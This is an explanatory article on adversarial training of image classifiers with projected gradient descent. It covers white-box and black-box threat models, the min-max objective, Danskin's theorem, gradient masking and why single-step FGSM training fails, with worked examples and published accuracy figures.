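# Adversarial training with projected gradient descent: robustness to white-box attacks and remaining vulnerability to black-box attacks

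## What do white-box and black-box attackers know, and how are their results related?

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent (PGD) is a method for making neural networks harder to fool. PGD changes an input, usually an image, in many small steps until the network misclassifies it, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Throughout training, the network is shown these altered inputs with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues introduced the method in its present form in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). They tested it on image classifiers, which are still the most studied case.

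PGD needs the network's internal gradients, which outsiders usually lack. A network that withstands an attacker who can read its weights should in principle also withstand one who cannot, but in practice it may not. Explaining how this happens requires specifying what each attacker knows and how researchers measure accuracy under attack.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier takes an image's pixel values as a list of numbers, x, and returns a score for each class. It predicts the class with the highest score. The scores depend on the network's weights, θ, which training adjusts to lower a loss L(θ, x, y). The loss is small when the network gives the correct class y a high score relative to the other classes, and large when it does not. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 gives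 a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number that could change. Training uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. An attacker holds the weights fixed and uses the slopes with respect to the pixels. Each entry of this input gradient gives which way to change one pixel value to raise the loss, and how fast the loss will rise. Backpropagation, which computes the gradients for training, computes the input gradient just as efficiently.

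### Adversarial examples and the limits on them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, coined the term "adversarial examples" for almost imperceptibly altered images that a network misclassified. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces the problem to work from 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. The 2013 result was striking because the changes were so small. On handwritten digits, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable but still left about half of them correctly classified.

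The direction of the change matters far more than its size. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) explained why using a unit that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose every pixel shifts by a small amount ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. If the weights have average magnitude m, the sum moves by ε × m × n, so the effect grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect because the increases and decreases it causes in the sum mostly cancel.

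An attack is only meaningful if the change is limited, because otherwise the attacker could swap in a picture of something else. Researchers therefore fix a set of allowed changes, usually all those whose size is at most ε. The ℓ∞ norm measures size by the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm measures the straight-line length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel value.

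The limit ε = 8/255 comes from the way computers store images. Each pixel value is usually stored in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, from 0 to 255. Software rescales the values to between 0 and 1, so a step of one level becomes 1/255. Under the ℓ∞ norm, ε = 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each value by at most eight levels, about 3% of the range. A colour pixel has three values, for red, green and blue, and the limit applies to each. Some papers skip the rescaling and write ε = 8 for the same limit.

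Three datasets recur in this research. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet is a much larger collection of higher-resolution photographs, usually sorted into 1,000 classes.

The usual limits differ between datasets. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, uses an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues allowed 0.3, or about 76 grey levels. Such a large limit is reasonable for MNIST because nearly all its pixels are either ink or blank paper, and people can still read the digits. At 0.5, the test would be meaningless because the attacker could turn any image into a uniform grey square.

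The leaderboard's limit for ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, which is neither looser nor tighter overall than the ℓ∞ limit. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ limit allows, produces a change of ℓ2 length 1.74, well over 0.5. But the ℓ2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by 127 levels, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. Robustness under one norm therefore does not guarantee robustness under the other.

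### What each attacker can see

A white-box attacker uses the target's weights and gradients. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026), for example, assumes that the attacker knows the architecture, parameters, defence mechanism, loss function and gradients, but cannot alter the training data or the weights. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it because of Kerckhoffs' principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows how it works. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend the principle as the starting point for any defence in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

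A black-box attacker does without the weights and gradients. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, sorted attacks by the information they use, and their scheme yields three kinds of black-box attack:

- A transfer attack prepares adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate, to which the attacker has full access, and then tries them on the target.
- A score-based attack sends altered inputs to the target and reads the class scores that come back. If the score of the correct class drops, the change was a useful one.
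- A label-only attack, also called decision-based, sends inputs too but sees only the predicted class, so most small changes produce no visible response.

Transfer works because different networks make some of the same mistakes, though how many they share varies widely. In an early MNIST experiment by Szegedy and colleagues, examples made on a network with two layers of 200 units caused a 20.3% error rate on a network with two layers of 100. The rate was 6.6% in the opposite direction.

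Actual attacks do not always fit one category. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 164 black-box attacks and found that their assumptions varied widely. Some services return scores for only the few most likely classes, and some attacks combine a surrogate with queries to the target. Papers also define "black-box" differently. The black-box results in Mądry and colleagues' main tables all come from transfer attacks, and one of the surrogates is an independently trained copy of the defended network. An attacker who can build such a copy knows the architecture and the training procedure. NIST would call that attacker "gray-box", and reserves "black-box" for one who knows almost nothing beyond the answers to queries.

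### Why one attack's result is only an upper estimate

Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test inputs that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed change. A defender wants to know the robust accuracy, but nobody can compute it directly for a network of useful size. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can move up to eight levels in either direction, each value has up to 17 possible settings, and the number of combinations has nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, meaning that no efficient general method is known.

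Researchers run attacks instead. For each input, an attack returns one altered version from the allowed set. If the network is right under every allowed change, it is right on that version too. Every input that counts towards robust accuracy therefore also counts towards accuracy under the attack, which gives

accuracy under any attack ≥ robust accuracy.

The inequality holds for weak and strong attacks, with or without gradients. It also holds for clean accuracy, which is the accuracy under an attack that changes nothing. A stronger attack lowers the estimate towards the true value, but no attack can lower it past that value.

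An attacker who has the network's weights can run any black-box attack, either by querying a private copy of the network and ignoring the gradients or by building a surrogate. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues call white-box attacks a "strict super-set" of black-box ones. The best white-box attack must therefore do at least as well as the best black-box attack, as long as both are limited to the same set of changes to the input.

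However, PGD is only one white-box attack, and it may not be the best. Mądry and colleagues conceded that PGD might miss isolated points with a much higher loss. They looked for such points by starting PGD from 100,000 random positions around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. This is good evidence about searches that follow the gradient, but weaker evidence about other searches.

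Suppose a network classifies 100 test images correctly. PGD fools it on 50 of them, and a query attack with the same perturbation limit fools it on 20, so accuracy is 50% under PGD and 80% under the query attack. PGD is much stronger by this measure. But if three of the 20 are images on which PGD failed, the two attacks together fool the network on 53 images. Robust accuracy is therefore at most 47%, slightly below the upper bound of 50% from PGD alone. This lower bound can't be calculated from the two totals, which are compatible with anything from 50 to 70 distinct images.

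For that reason Carlini and colleagues tell evaluators to compare attacks image by image, and to count an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. AutoAttack, the standard test behind RobustBench, does this by running three gradient-based attacks and then the gradient-free Square Attack, each only on the images where all earlier attacks failed.

Three extra images in a hundred would be a modest correction. If a gradient-free attack found many images that PGD missed, or beat it outright, the likely explanation would be gradient masking, in which adversarial examples exist but the model's gradients do not lead to them. This possibility explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, while *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) states that demonstrating white-box security is not enough. Both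 are right, because the implication holds for an ideal white-box evaluation, but a real one consists of a few attacks that may fail even when adversarial examples exist.

Percentages from different papers are also comparable only if they are percentages of the same thing. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. This result could be reported as an error rate of 54.2% on all images under attack, or as an attack success rate of 47.5% on the images that the network had classified correctly before the attack. In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) instead define attack success rate as the share of all inputs on which the prediction changes, whether or not it was correct before.

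### Four meanings of "still vulnerable to black-box attacks"

The claim that a PGD-trained network is still vulnerable to black-box attacks can mean at least four different things, each of which needs its own evidence.

"Remaining vulnerability" to black-box attacks may mean only that these attacks still cause some errors within the perturbation limit. When the same CIFAR-10 network was tested on PGD examples made on the independently trained copy, its accuracy was 64.2%, about 23 points below its clean accuracy. An attacker without the weights can therefore lower accuracy substantially. But the white-box attack lowered it further, and the result gives no reason to think that PGD training is especially weak against black-box attacks.

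A more serious claim is that gradient-free attacks find errors that PGD misses. If they often do, the published white-box figure overstates the network's robustness. Testing this requires an image-by-image comparison of the attacks under the same perturbation limit. The drop to 64.2% is not enough to show it, because PGD may already have caused the network to misclassify the same images.

People also call a model vulnerable to black-box attacks when the attacker has used changes that training did not cover, such as a larger ε, a different norm, or a rotation of the image. The inequality does not apply here, because the two sets of allowed changes are different. Carlini and colleagues hold that such an attack does not break a defence that was never claimed to resist it, but they consider the finding important because it may show that the defence has little practical use. An attacker with full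 access could make the same changes, so the weakness comes from the limit chosen for training and has little to do with black-box access.

Finally, the claim may be that PGD training helps less against black-box attackers than against white-box ones. Testing this requires an ordinary network for comparison. Suppose the ordinary network classifies none of 100 images correctly under PGD and 60 under a query attack, while the PGD-trained network classifies 50 and 80 correctly. Training has then gained 50 images against the white-box attacker and only 20 against the black-box attacker, even though the trained network makes fewer mistakes against the black-box attacker, 20 compared with 50. Part of the difference in gains arises because a weaker attack causes fewer errors for training to prevent. For a defender whose weights will stay secret, though, the smaller gain is the relevant one, and it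 has to justify any downsides of the training.

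## How does PGD make training examples, and how does a network learn from them?

For each batch of training images, PGD training first alters the images to attack the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues derived both steps from a single objective.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss L(θ, x, y) over the training images x and their labels y. A low loss at x does not guarantee a low loss at nearby points, so adversarial examples can lie right beside images that the network classifies confidently. Mądry and colleagues therefore replaced the loss at x with the highest loss that an attacker can reach from x:

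minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here δ is the perturbation, a list of changes to the pixel values, and S is the set of allowed perturbations. Under an ℓ∞ limit, S contains every δ whose entries all lie between −ε and ε.

The expression in square brackets is the inner maximisation, the attacker's problem, in which the weights θ stay fixed and only δ varies. The outer minimisation is the defender's problem of finding weights that keep the loss low even under the worst allowed perturbation. Because the maximum sits inside the minimum, the attacker picks δ after seeing θ, so the objective describes a white-box attacker. Mądry and colleagues trace problems of this form to the statistician Abraham Wald, citing his papers from 1939 onwards.

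If the inner maximum of the cross-entropy loss at an image is below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), no allowed change to that image can fool the network, whatever the attacker knows. This is because a loss below 0.69 means the network gives the correct class a probability above one half, so no other class can have a higher probability. But the inner maximum, like robust accuracy, is usually impossible to compute, and PGD gives only a lower bound on it.

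A correct prediction can also have a higher loss than an error. *Mathematics of Data* (Cevher, 2023), a lecture course, gives an example with four classes, of which the first is correct. One perturbation leads to probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, which is an error with a loss of 0.71. Another leads to 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25, which is a correct prediction with a loss of 1.35. An attack that maximises cross-entropy will select the second perturbation, even though only the first causes an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the attacker instead maximise, for each wrong class, the amount by which its score exceeds the correct class's score, then keep the perturbation with the largest excess. If the excess is positive, the prediction is an error.

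### The PGD update

PGD attacks the inner maximisation by repeating one rule. If x(t) is the altered image after t steps, the next one is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y)) ]

The attacker usually starts the search at a random point by adding a random amount between −ε and ε to each pixel value, so that repeated runs explore different parts of the allowed set.

At each step, a forward pass through the network computes the loss, and a backward pass computes the input gradient ∇ₓL at the current altered image. PGD recomputes this gradient at every step because it can differ a great deal from the gradient at the original image.

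The sign function then replaces each slope with its sign, +1 or −1 (or 0 if the slope is exactly zero), so every pixel value with a non-zero slope moves by the same amount, the step size α. Mądry and colleagues chose this version because it makes α easier to set. Raw slopes can be tiny when a network is very confident, and steps proportional to them would barely change the image. The sign also suits the ℓ∞ limit, which applies to each pixel value separately. Under an ℓ2 limit, which applies to the combined change across all pixel values, Mądry and colleagues step along the gradient itself, rescaled to a fixed length.

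Π is the projection, which moves a point that has left the allowed set back to the nearest point inside it. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. If a pixel starts at 100 on the scale of 0 to 255 and ε is 8, it must stay between 92 and 108, so a step to 110 becomes 108. For the ℓ2 norm, the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The result must also be a valid image, so with the same ε of 8 in the ℓ∞ case, a pixel that starts at 3 can rise to 11 but cannot fall below 0. Standard implementations such as the CleverHans library let the user set the minimum and maximum input values separately from ε.

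The name "projected gradient descent" is slightly misleading, since the attacker increases the loss. Mądry and colleagues describe the method as descent on the negative loss, while Cevher argues that it should be called gradient ascent. FGSM is the special case of PGD with a single step of size ε from the original image.

The number of steps and their size have to fit the perturbation limit. Mądry and colleagues trained with these settings:

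| Dataset | ε | Steps | Step size | Greatest total movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (pixels from 0 to 1) | 0.3 | 40 | 0.01 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (pixels from 0 to 255) | 8 | 7 | 2 | 14 |

Either total is enough to move a pixel from its original value to the limit, but not from one end of the allowed range to the other, a distance of 0.6 on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. When the same researchers later tested networks at many values of ε, they used 100 steps of 2.5 × ε/100. These steps total 2.5ε, which is enough to reach any part of the boundary from any start. The defaults in torchattacks, another attack library, have the same ratio of total to limit, with ten steps of 2/255 for a limit of 8/255.

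### A worked example

An invented image with only two pixel values shows why several steps can beat one. Let the perturbation be (δ1, δ2), with each entry between −1 and 1, and let the loss be

L = δ1(1 − 2δ2) + 2δ2

The slope with respect to δ1 is 1 − 2δ2, and the slope with respect to δ2 is 2 − 2δ1. Each slope depends on the other entry, so the best direction to move one pixel value depends on the current value of the other.

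At the start, (0, 0), the slopes are 1 and 2. Both are positive, so FGSM raises both entries by the full amount and lands on (1, 1), where the loss is 1. PGD with a step size of 0.4 sets off in the same direction but checks the slopes again on the way:

| Step | Slopes at the current point | Point before projection | Point after projection | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.88 |
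| 2 | (0.2, 1.2) | (0.8, 0.8) | (0.8, 0.8) | 1.12 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.4) | (0.4, 1.2) | (0.4, 1) | 1.6 |
| 4 | (−1, 1.2) | (0, 1.4) | (0, 1) | 2 |
| 5 | (−1, 2) | (−0.4, 1.4) | (−0.4, 1) | 2.4 |
| 6 | (−1, 2.8) | (−0.8, 1.4) | (−0.8, 1) | 2.8 |
| 7 | (−1, 3.6) | (−1.2, 1.4) | (−1, 1) | 3 |

Once δ2 passes 0.5, the slope for δ1 turns negative, so PGD starts decreasing δ1 at the third step. The projection first acts at that step, when it cuts δ2 from 1.2 to 1. It then keeps δ2 at 1 as δ1 decreases along the edge of the square, and at the last step it also stops δ1 at −1. The final loss of 3 is the highest in the square.

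If the loss were linear, such as L = δ1 + 2δ2, the slopes would be the same everywhere. One full-size step from the centre would reach the corner with the highest loss, so more steps would not help. Real networks are non-linear, but they can be nearly linear over a small enough distance. Mądry and colleagues found that at small ε, FGSM often produces examples close to those of PGD.

PGD can also fail on this problem. From a start at (0.9, −0.9), one step leads to (1, −0.5), where the loss is 1. The slope for δ2 is now zero, and the slope for δ1 points past the edge of the allowed region, so the search stays there. This point is a local maximum: no small allowed move increases the loss, although the opposite corner has a loss of 3. The usual remedy is to try another random start.

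### The training loop and its cost

To train a network, the defender runs this search as part of normal training. In the pseudocode below, K is the number of attack steps and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights.

```
for each pass through the training data:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:

        # inner maximisation: attack the current network
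        x_adv = x + random noise between −ε and ε
        clip x_adv to the valid pixel range
        repeat K times:
            g = gradient of L(θ, x_adv, y) with respect to x_adv
            x_adv = x_adv + α · sign(g)
            clip x_adv to between x − ε and x + ε
            clip x_adv to the valid pixel range

        # outer minimisation: one ordinary training step
        h = gradient of the average L(θ, x_adv, y) with respect to θ
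        θ = θ − η · h
```

The training loop discards its adversarial examples after each weight update, because they were the worst points for the old weights. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD only once per image in each pass through the data. Running it from several starting points brought no benefit in training, because every image gets a new random start on the next pass.

Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computation. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021) lists the original CIFAR-10 settings as 200 passes through the data, in batches of 128, with an initial learning rate of 0.1. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so training makes ten million adversarial examples and takes 70 million attack steps, seven for each example. According to *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), this training took about four days on one Titan X graphics card.

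Training compute can be measured in pairs of forward and backward passes. Standard training needs one pair per batch. PGD training needs K pairs for the attack and one for the weight update, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives as K + 1 times the standard compute, or eight times for the CIFAR-10 settings and 41 times for the MNIST settings. Using the trained network takes no extra compute, because the attack runs only during training.

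The count is somewhat too high because an attack step needs slopes only for the pixels, not for the weights. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) counts a full training step as three forward passes and an attack step as about two. With ten attack steps and TRADES, a loss that also compares the network's outputs on clean and altered images, the total was 27 forward passes, nine times as many as standard training. By the same accounting, plain seven-step PGD training needs 17 forward passes, a little under six times as many as standard training.

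### What the network has to learn

A robust network needs a boundary between classes that avoids the entire allowed set around each training image, which under an ℓ∞ limit is a box centred on the image. This boundary may have to be far more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves, and Mądry and colleagues found that small networks could not learn it. Their smallest MNIST networks predicted the same class for every input under PGD training, although the same networks reached good accuracy with ordinary training.

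Network size also made a large difference on CIFAR-10. After PGD training, the average loss on the adversarial training examples was 1.11 for a standard-width network and 0.0218 for one with layers ten times wider. These losses measure only how well each network fits its training examples. On new images, even the wide network misclassified more than half of the PGD examples.

Mądry and colleagues could see part of what the network had learned on MNIST. Its first layer had 32 filters, small pattern detectors that slide across the image, but it used only three. Each of the three had a single non-zero weight, so it rescaled the image and set every value below some threshold to zero. This defence suits images of ink on blank paper because an attacker with ε = 0.3 can raise a blank pixel from 0 to at most 0.3, and a threshold above 0.3 removes that change completely. The researchers also tried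 building such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image.

### Why train at the worst point? Danskin's theorem

The outer minimisation requires the slope of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. For one image, this loss is φ(θ) = max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y). The training loop uses a simpler calculation: it computes the slope of the ordinary loss at the one point that PGD found. This calculation does not account for the fact that the worst point may move when the weights change.

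Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation from the 1960s, gives conditions under which ignoring it is correct. The set S must be closed and bounded, and L must have slopes with respect to θ that vary continuously with both θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A one-weight example illustrates this. Let the loss be 2θδ − δ², with θ and δ both between −1 and 1. The worst perturbation is δ = θ, so the worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ², with slope 2θ. If δ is instead held fixed, the slope of 2θδ − δ² with respect to θ is 2δ, which is also 2θ when δ = θ. The slopes match because the loss is flat in δ at its peak, so the small shift in the peak as θ changes adds nothing to the slope.

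The theorem lets the defender treat the worst point as an ordinary training image, without working out how each step of PGD would have changed with the weights. But real networks do not meet all the theorem's conditions.

The continuity condition fails because most image classifiers contain ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself for positive ones, creating a kink at zero. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks take up no volume and that training will practically never land on one. They also acknowledged that PGD finds local maxima, while the theorem requires the true maximum. They therefore applied the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The weight update then lowers the worst-case loss for an attacker confined to that region, whereas the objective covers every perturbation the attacker is allowed. *Optimization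 and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner maximization can give a useless update direction, and constructs a case in which the resulting gradient is zero and training stops.

The requirement of a single worst point caused the most trouble. Mądry and colleagues stated a corollary without it, in which moving the weights along −h lowers the worst-case loss whenever h, the gradient at any worst point, is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false. The simplest counterexample, which Cevher uses in the lectures, is a loss of θδ with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is equally bad, and choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1. By the corollary, lowering θ should then lower |θ|, but |θ| rises. Mądry and colleagues had correctly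 proved that the worst-case loss rises along h, and then inferred that it must fall along −h. That holds for smooth functions, but at a kink a function can rise in both directions.

In that example θ = 0 was already the best weight, but the problem can also arise when improvement is possible. Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations, A and B, tie for the highest loss. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is (3, 1) under A and (−2, 1) under B. Training on A alone changes the weights by −3t and −t for some small t. This lowers the loss under A by 10t but raises the loss under B by 5t, so the worst-case loss rises. Lowering only the second weight by t would have reduced both losses by t.

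Near-ties are common, though exact ties may be rare. In the seminar talk *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, Cevher showed that PGD runs from different starts end at clearly separate perturbations with very similar losses. If two losses are close but not equal, a small enough weight update still lowers the worst-case loss, but an update of ordinary size might not.

In practice the flaw seems to do little harm. Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily throughout training. Latorre and colleagues built an alternative that combines several worst points to find a direction that actually lowers the worst-case loss. On CIFAR-10, their method made training more stable and improved robustness faster in the early stages. Yet plain PGD training did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common way to rescale a network's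 internal values, and the researchers write that current theory cannot explain why.

The alternation between attacker and defender may also fail to converge, even for a linear classifier, as Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. Their proof assumes each side responds optimally to the other's last move, whereas the usual training loop changes the weights only slightly before the next attack. So Danskin's theorem is better seen as a motivation for PGD training than as a proof that it works, and the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

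### How well does PGD solve the inner problem?

A neural network's loss can have many local maxima within the allowed set, and a search that climbs from one starting point might easily stop at a poor one. Earlier researchers had concluded that the inner problem was too hard and used a linear approximation instead, which leads to FGSM. In Mądry and colleagues' 100,000-start experiment, the losses clustered tightly on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, which suggests that the problem is less difficult than it looks. The experiment covered five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

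The final losses were much lower on the PGD-trained networks than on the ordinary ones. In shorter experiments with 20 starts per image, the loss levelled off after a few steps. The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as expected for two random points in the allowed set. On the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

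The loss had many separate peaks of similar height, so it hardly mattered which one PGD climbed. For the inner maximisation, one run per image will therefore usually come close to the highest loss that any number of runs could reach. However, having many peaks of similar height conflicts with the requirement in Danskin's theorem that there be a single worst point.

PGD runs that reach similar losses can still produce different predictions. If the peaks lie close to the boundary between two classes, a slightly higher peak can turn a correct prediction into an error. On the MNIST test set, strengthening the attack from one run of 40 steps to 20 runs of 100 steps lowered the PGD-trained network's accuracy from 93.2% to 89.3%.

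### From PGD to every first-order attack

PGD is a first-order attack, which means it relies on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Based on the restart experiments, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack using only these gradients would find significantly better local maxima. If so, a network that resists PGD should resist all first-order attacks. They compared this to modern cryptography, where systems are designed to be secure only against attackers with a realistic amount of computing time. They reasoned that an attacker limited to first-order methods is a realistic one to defend against, because nearly all large optimisation problems in machine learning are solved with such methods.

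The conjecture allows modest improvements on PGD. Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) picked the step size at random during the attack and got better results than classical PGD on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, without extra computation. Their result shows that a given run of PGD is not the best first-order attack for the amount of computation it uses, but it doesn't show that much higher peaks exist.

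Mądry and colleagues expected even stronger protection against black-box attackers. They called attacks that get no gradients from the target "zero order". If an attacker who sees the gradients cannot find a damaging perturbation, one who has to guess or estimate them should do worse.

That argument assumes that the gradients are helpful and that PGD misses nothing important by following them. The restarts only partly support this assumption, because isolated, much higher maxima could still exist. If PGD would reach a higher peak from only 3 in every 100,000 starting points in the allowed set, there would still be a 5% chance that 100,000 random starts would all miss those points.

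A region can span most of the allowed range of every pixel value and still fill a tiny fraction of the total volume. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so a box that covers 99% of the allowed range of each one fills only 0.99^3072 of the volume, or about 4 parts in 100 trillion. Any feasible number of random starts would probably miss it.

More starts also cannot correct an error that all the runs share. Every run followed gradients of the same loss, so where these are zero or point the wrong way, all 100,000 can fail. Mądry and colleagues saw this happen when they tested their MNIST network, trained with an ℓ∞ limit, under an ℓ2 limit. PGD found hardly any adversarial examples, even with perturbations big enough to change which digit a person would see. A label-only attack, which uses no gradients, showed that the network was much more fragile, so an attacker with less information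 did better than PGD against a PGD-trained network. Mądry and colleagues wrote that the likely cause was the network's learned thresholds, which block small changes to the pixels and also hide the gradient. This result does not refute the conjecture for the ℓ∞ limit, because the network was not trained for the ℓ2 limit.

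## Why is one gradient step not enough for training?

At larger perturbation limits, a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to withstand the single gradient step without becoming robust to any other attack. At small limits, FGSM and PGD find similar examples, so PGD's extra steps may add little. Training on FGSM examples also takes much less computation, since each batch needs two pairs of forward and backward passes instead of the eight that seven-step PGD needs.

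### An early success on ImageNet

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended adversarial training to ImageNet. They trained the image classifier Inception v3 on a mixture of clean images and adversarial examples from Step-LL, a variant of FGSM. Step-LL steps towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, whereas FGSM steps away from the correct class. When Step-LL could change each pixel value by up to 16 levels, an ordinary network classified 29.5% of images correctly and the adversarially trained one 73.9%, close to its 77.6% on clean images.

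Nearly all of this gain vanished when the attack took more steps. Under an iterative version of Step-LL with the same limit, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 1.5% and the ordinary network's was 0.7%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples but failed, and suggested that success might require much larger networks. But they had found that iterative examples transferred poorly between networks, so a black-box attacker seemed limited to single-step examples, which the adversarially trained network handled well.

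### Two ways to lower the training loss

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, showed that this reassurance was false. Single-step training with FGSM minimises the average of

L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

The weights θ appear twice in this expression because they determine both the loss at the altered image and the gradient used to produce that image. Training can therefore lower the loss by making the network robust, so that no allowed change leads to a high loss. Or it can distort the loss surface near each image so that the single step reaches a point with low loss, while other allowed changes still lead to much higher losses. Tramèr and colleagues call the second outcome a degenerate global minimum. Because it minimizes the training objective, nothing in the objective moves the weights away from it.

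The bend can be very slight. Take an invented image with one pixel value, which the attacker can change by any δ between −1 and 1, and compare two loss functions:

| Loss | Slope at δ = 0 | Where FGSM lands | Loss there | Highest loss for any δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + δ³ + 0.1δ | 0.1 | δ = 1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| 1 + δ³ − 0.1δ | −0.1 | δ = −1 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

If training turns the first function into the second, the training loss drops from 2.1 to 0.1, but the worst-case loss only falls from 2.1 to 1.9. The attacker can avoid the bend by moving away from zero before computing the slope. At δ = 0.5 the slope is 0.65, so another step of 0.5 reaches δ = 1, where the loss is highest. A first move to −0.5 works less well because the next step leads back to zero, where the loss is 1, but this is still higher than the 0.1 that FGSM reaches.

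### Gradient masking

The degenerate minimum is a case of gradient masking. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), a network masks its gradients if the local gradient does not usefully align with the direction of the nearest adversarial examples. An attacker who finds those examples by other means can still use them. The same paper calls masking one of the most common reasons a defence looks effective and later fails.

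Nobody has to intend it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), separated masking that a network learns from masking that a designer builds in, which they called obfuscated gradients. They found three built-in forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect, for instance because the defence includes an operation that has no slope.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence randomises the network or its input.
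- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large to use, often because the computation is extremely deep.

Single-step training can cause gradient masking without any of these. The network's gradient can point in the wrong direction even when it is exact and of normal size. Masking also comes in degrees, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) argues against treating it as binary.

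Athalye and colleagues also listed warning signs. *Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) used five of them to check a defence of its own:

| Check | Expected without masking | Accuracy found |
|---|---|---|
| More attack steps | Many steps beat one | 76.81% after one step, 44.83% after 40 |
| Transfer attack | White-box attack is stronger | 70.13% under transfer, 44.83% under white-box PGD |
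| Larger ε | Accuracy falls | 44.83% at 8/255, 8.12% at 64/255 |
| No effective limit | Accuracy reaches zero | 0% |
| Random search where PGD failed | No errors found | No errors in 100,000 points per image |

Passing these checks is reassuring but does not prove that PGD found every adversarial example. AutoAttack lowered the same network's accuracy to 39.43%, more than five percentage points below its accuracy under 40-step PGD.

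### What the random step revealed

Tramèr and colleagues tested the Inception v3 network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained with single-step attacks, using ε = 16/256. They attacked it with Step-LL examples transferred from another network, Inception v4, and with a new white-box attack that takes a random step of size ε/2 and then one gradient step of size ε/2. The table gives error rates as shares of all test images, including those the network gets wrong without an attack.

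| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Single-step-trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step on the network itself | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One gradient step on Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

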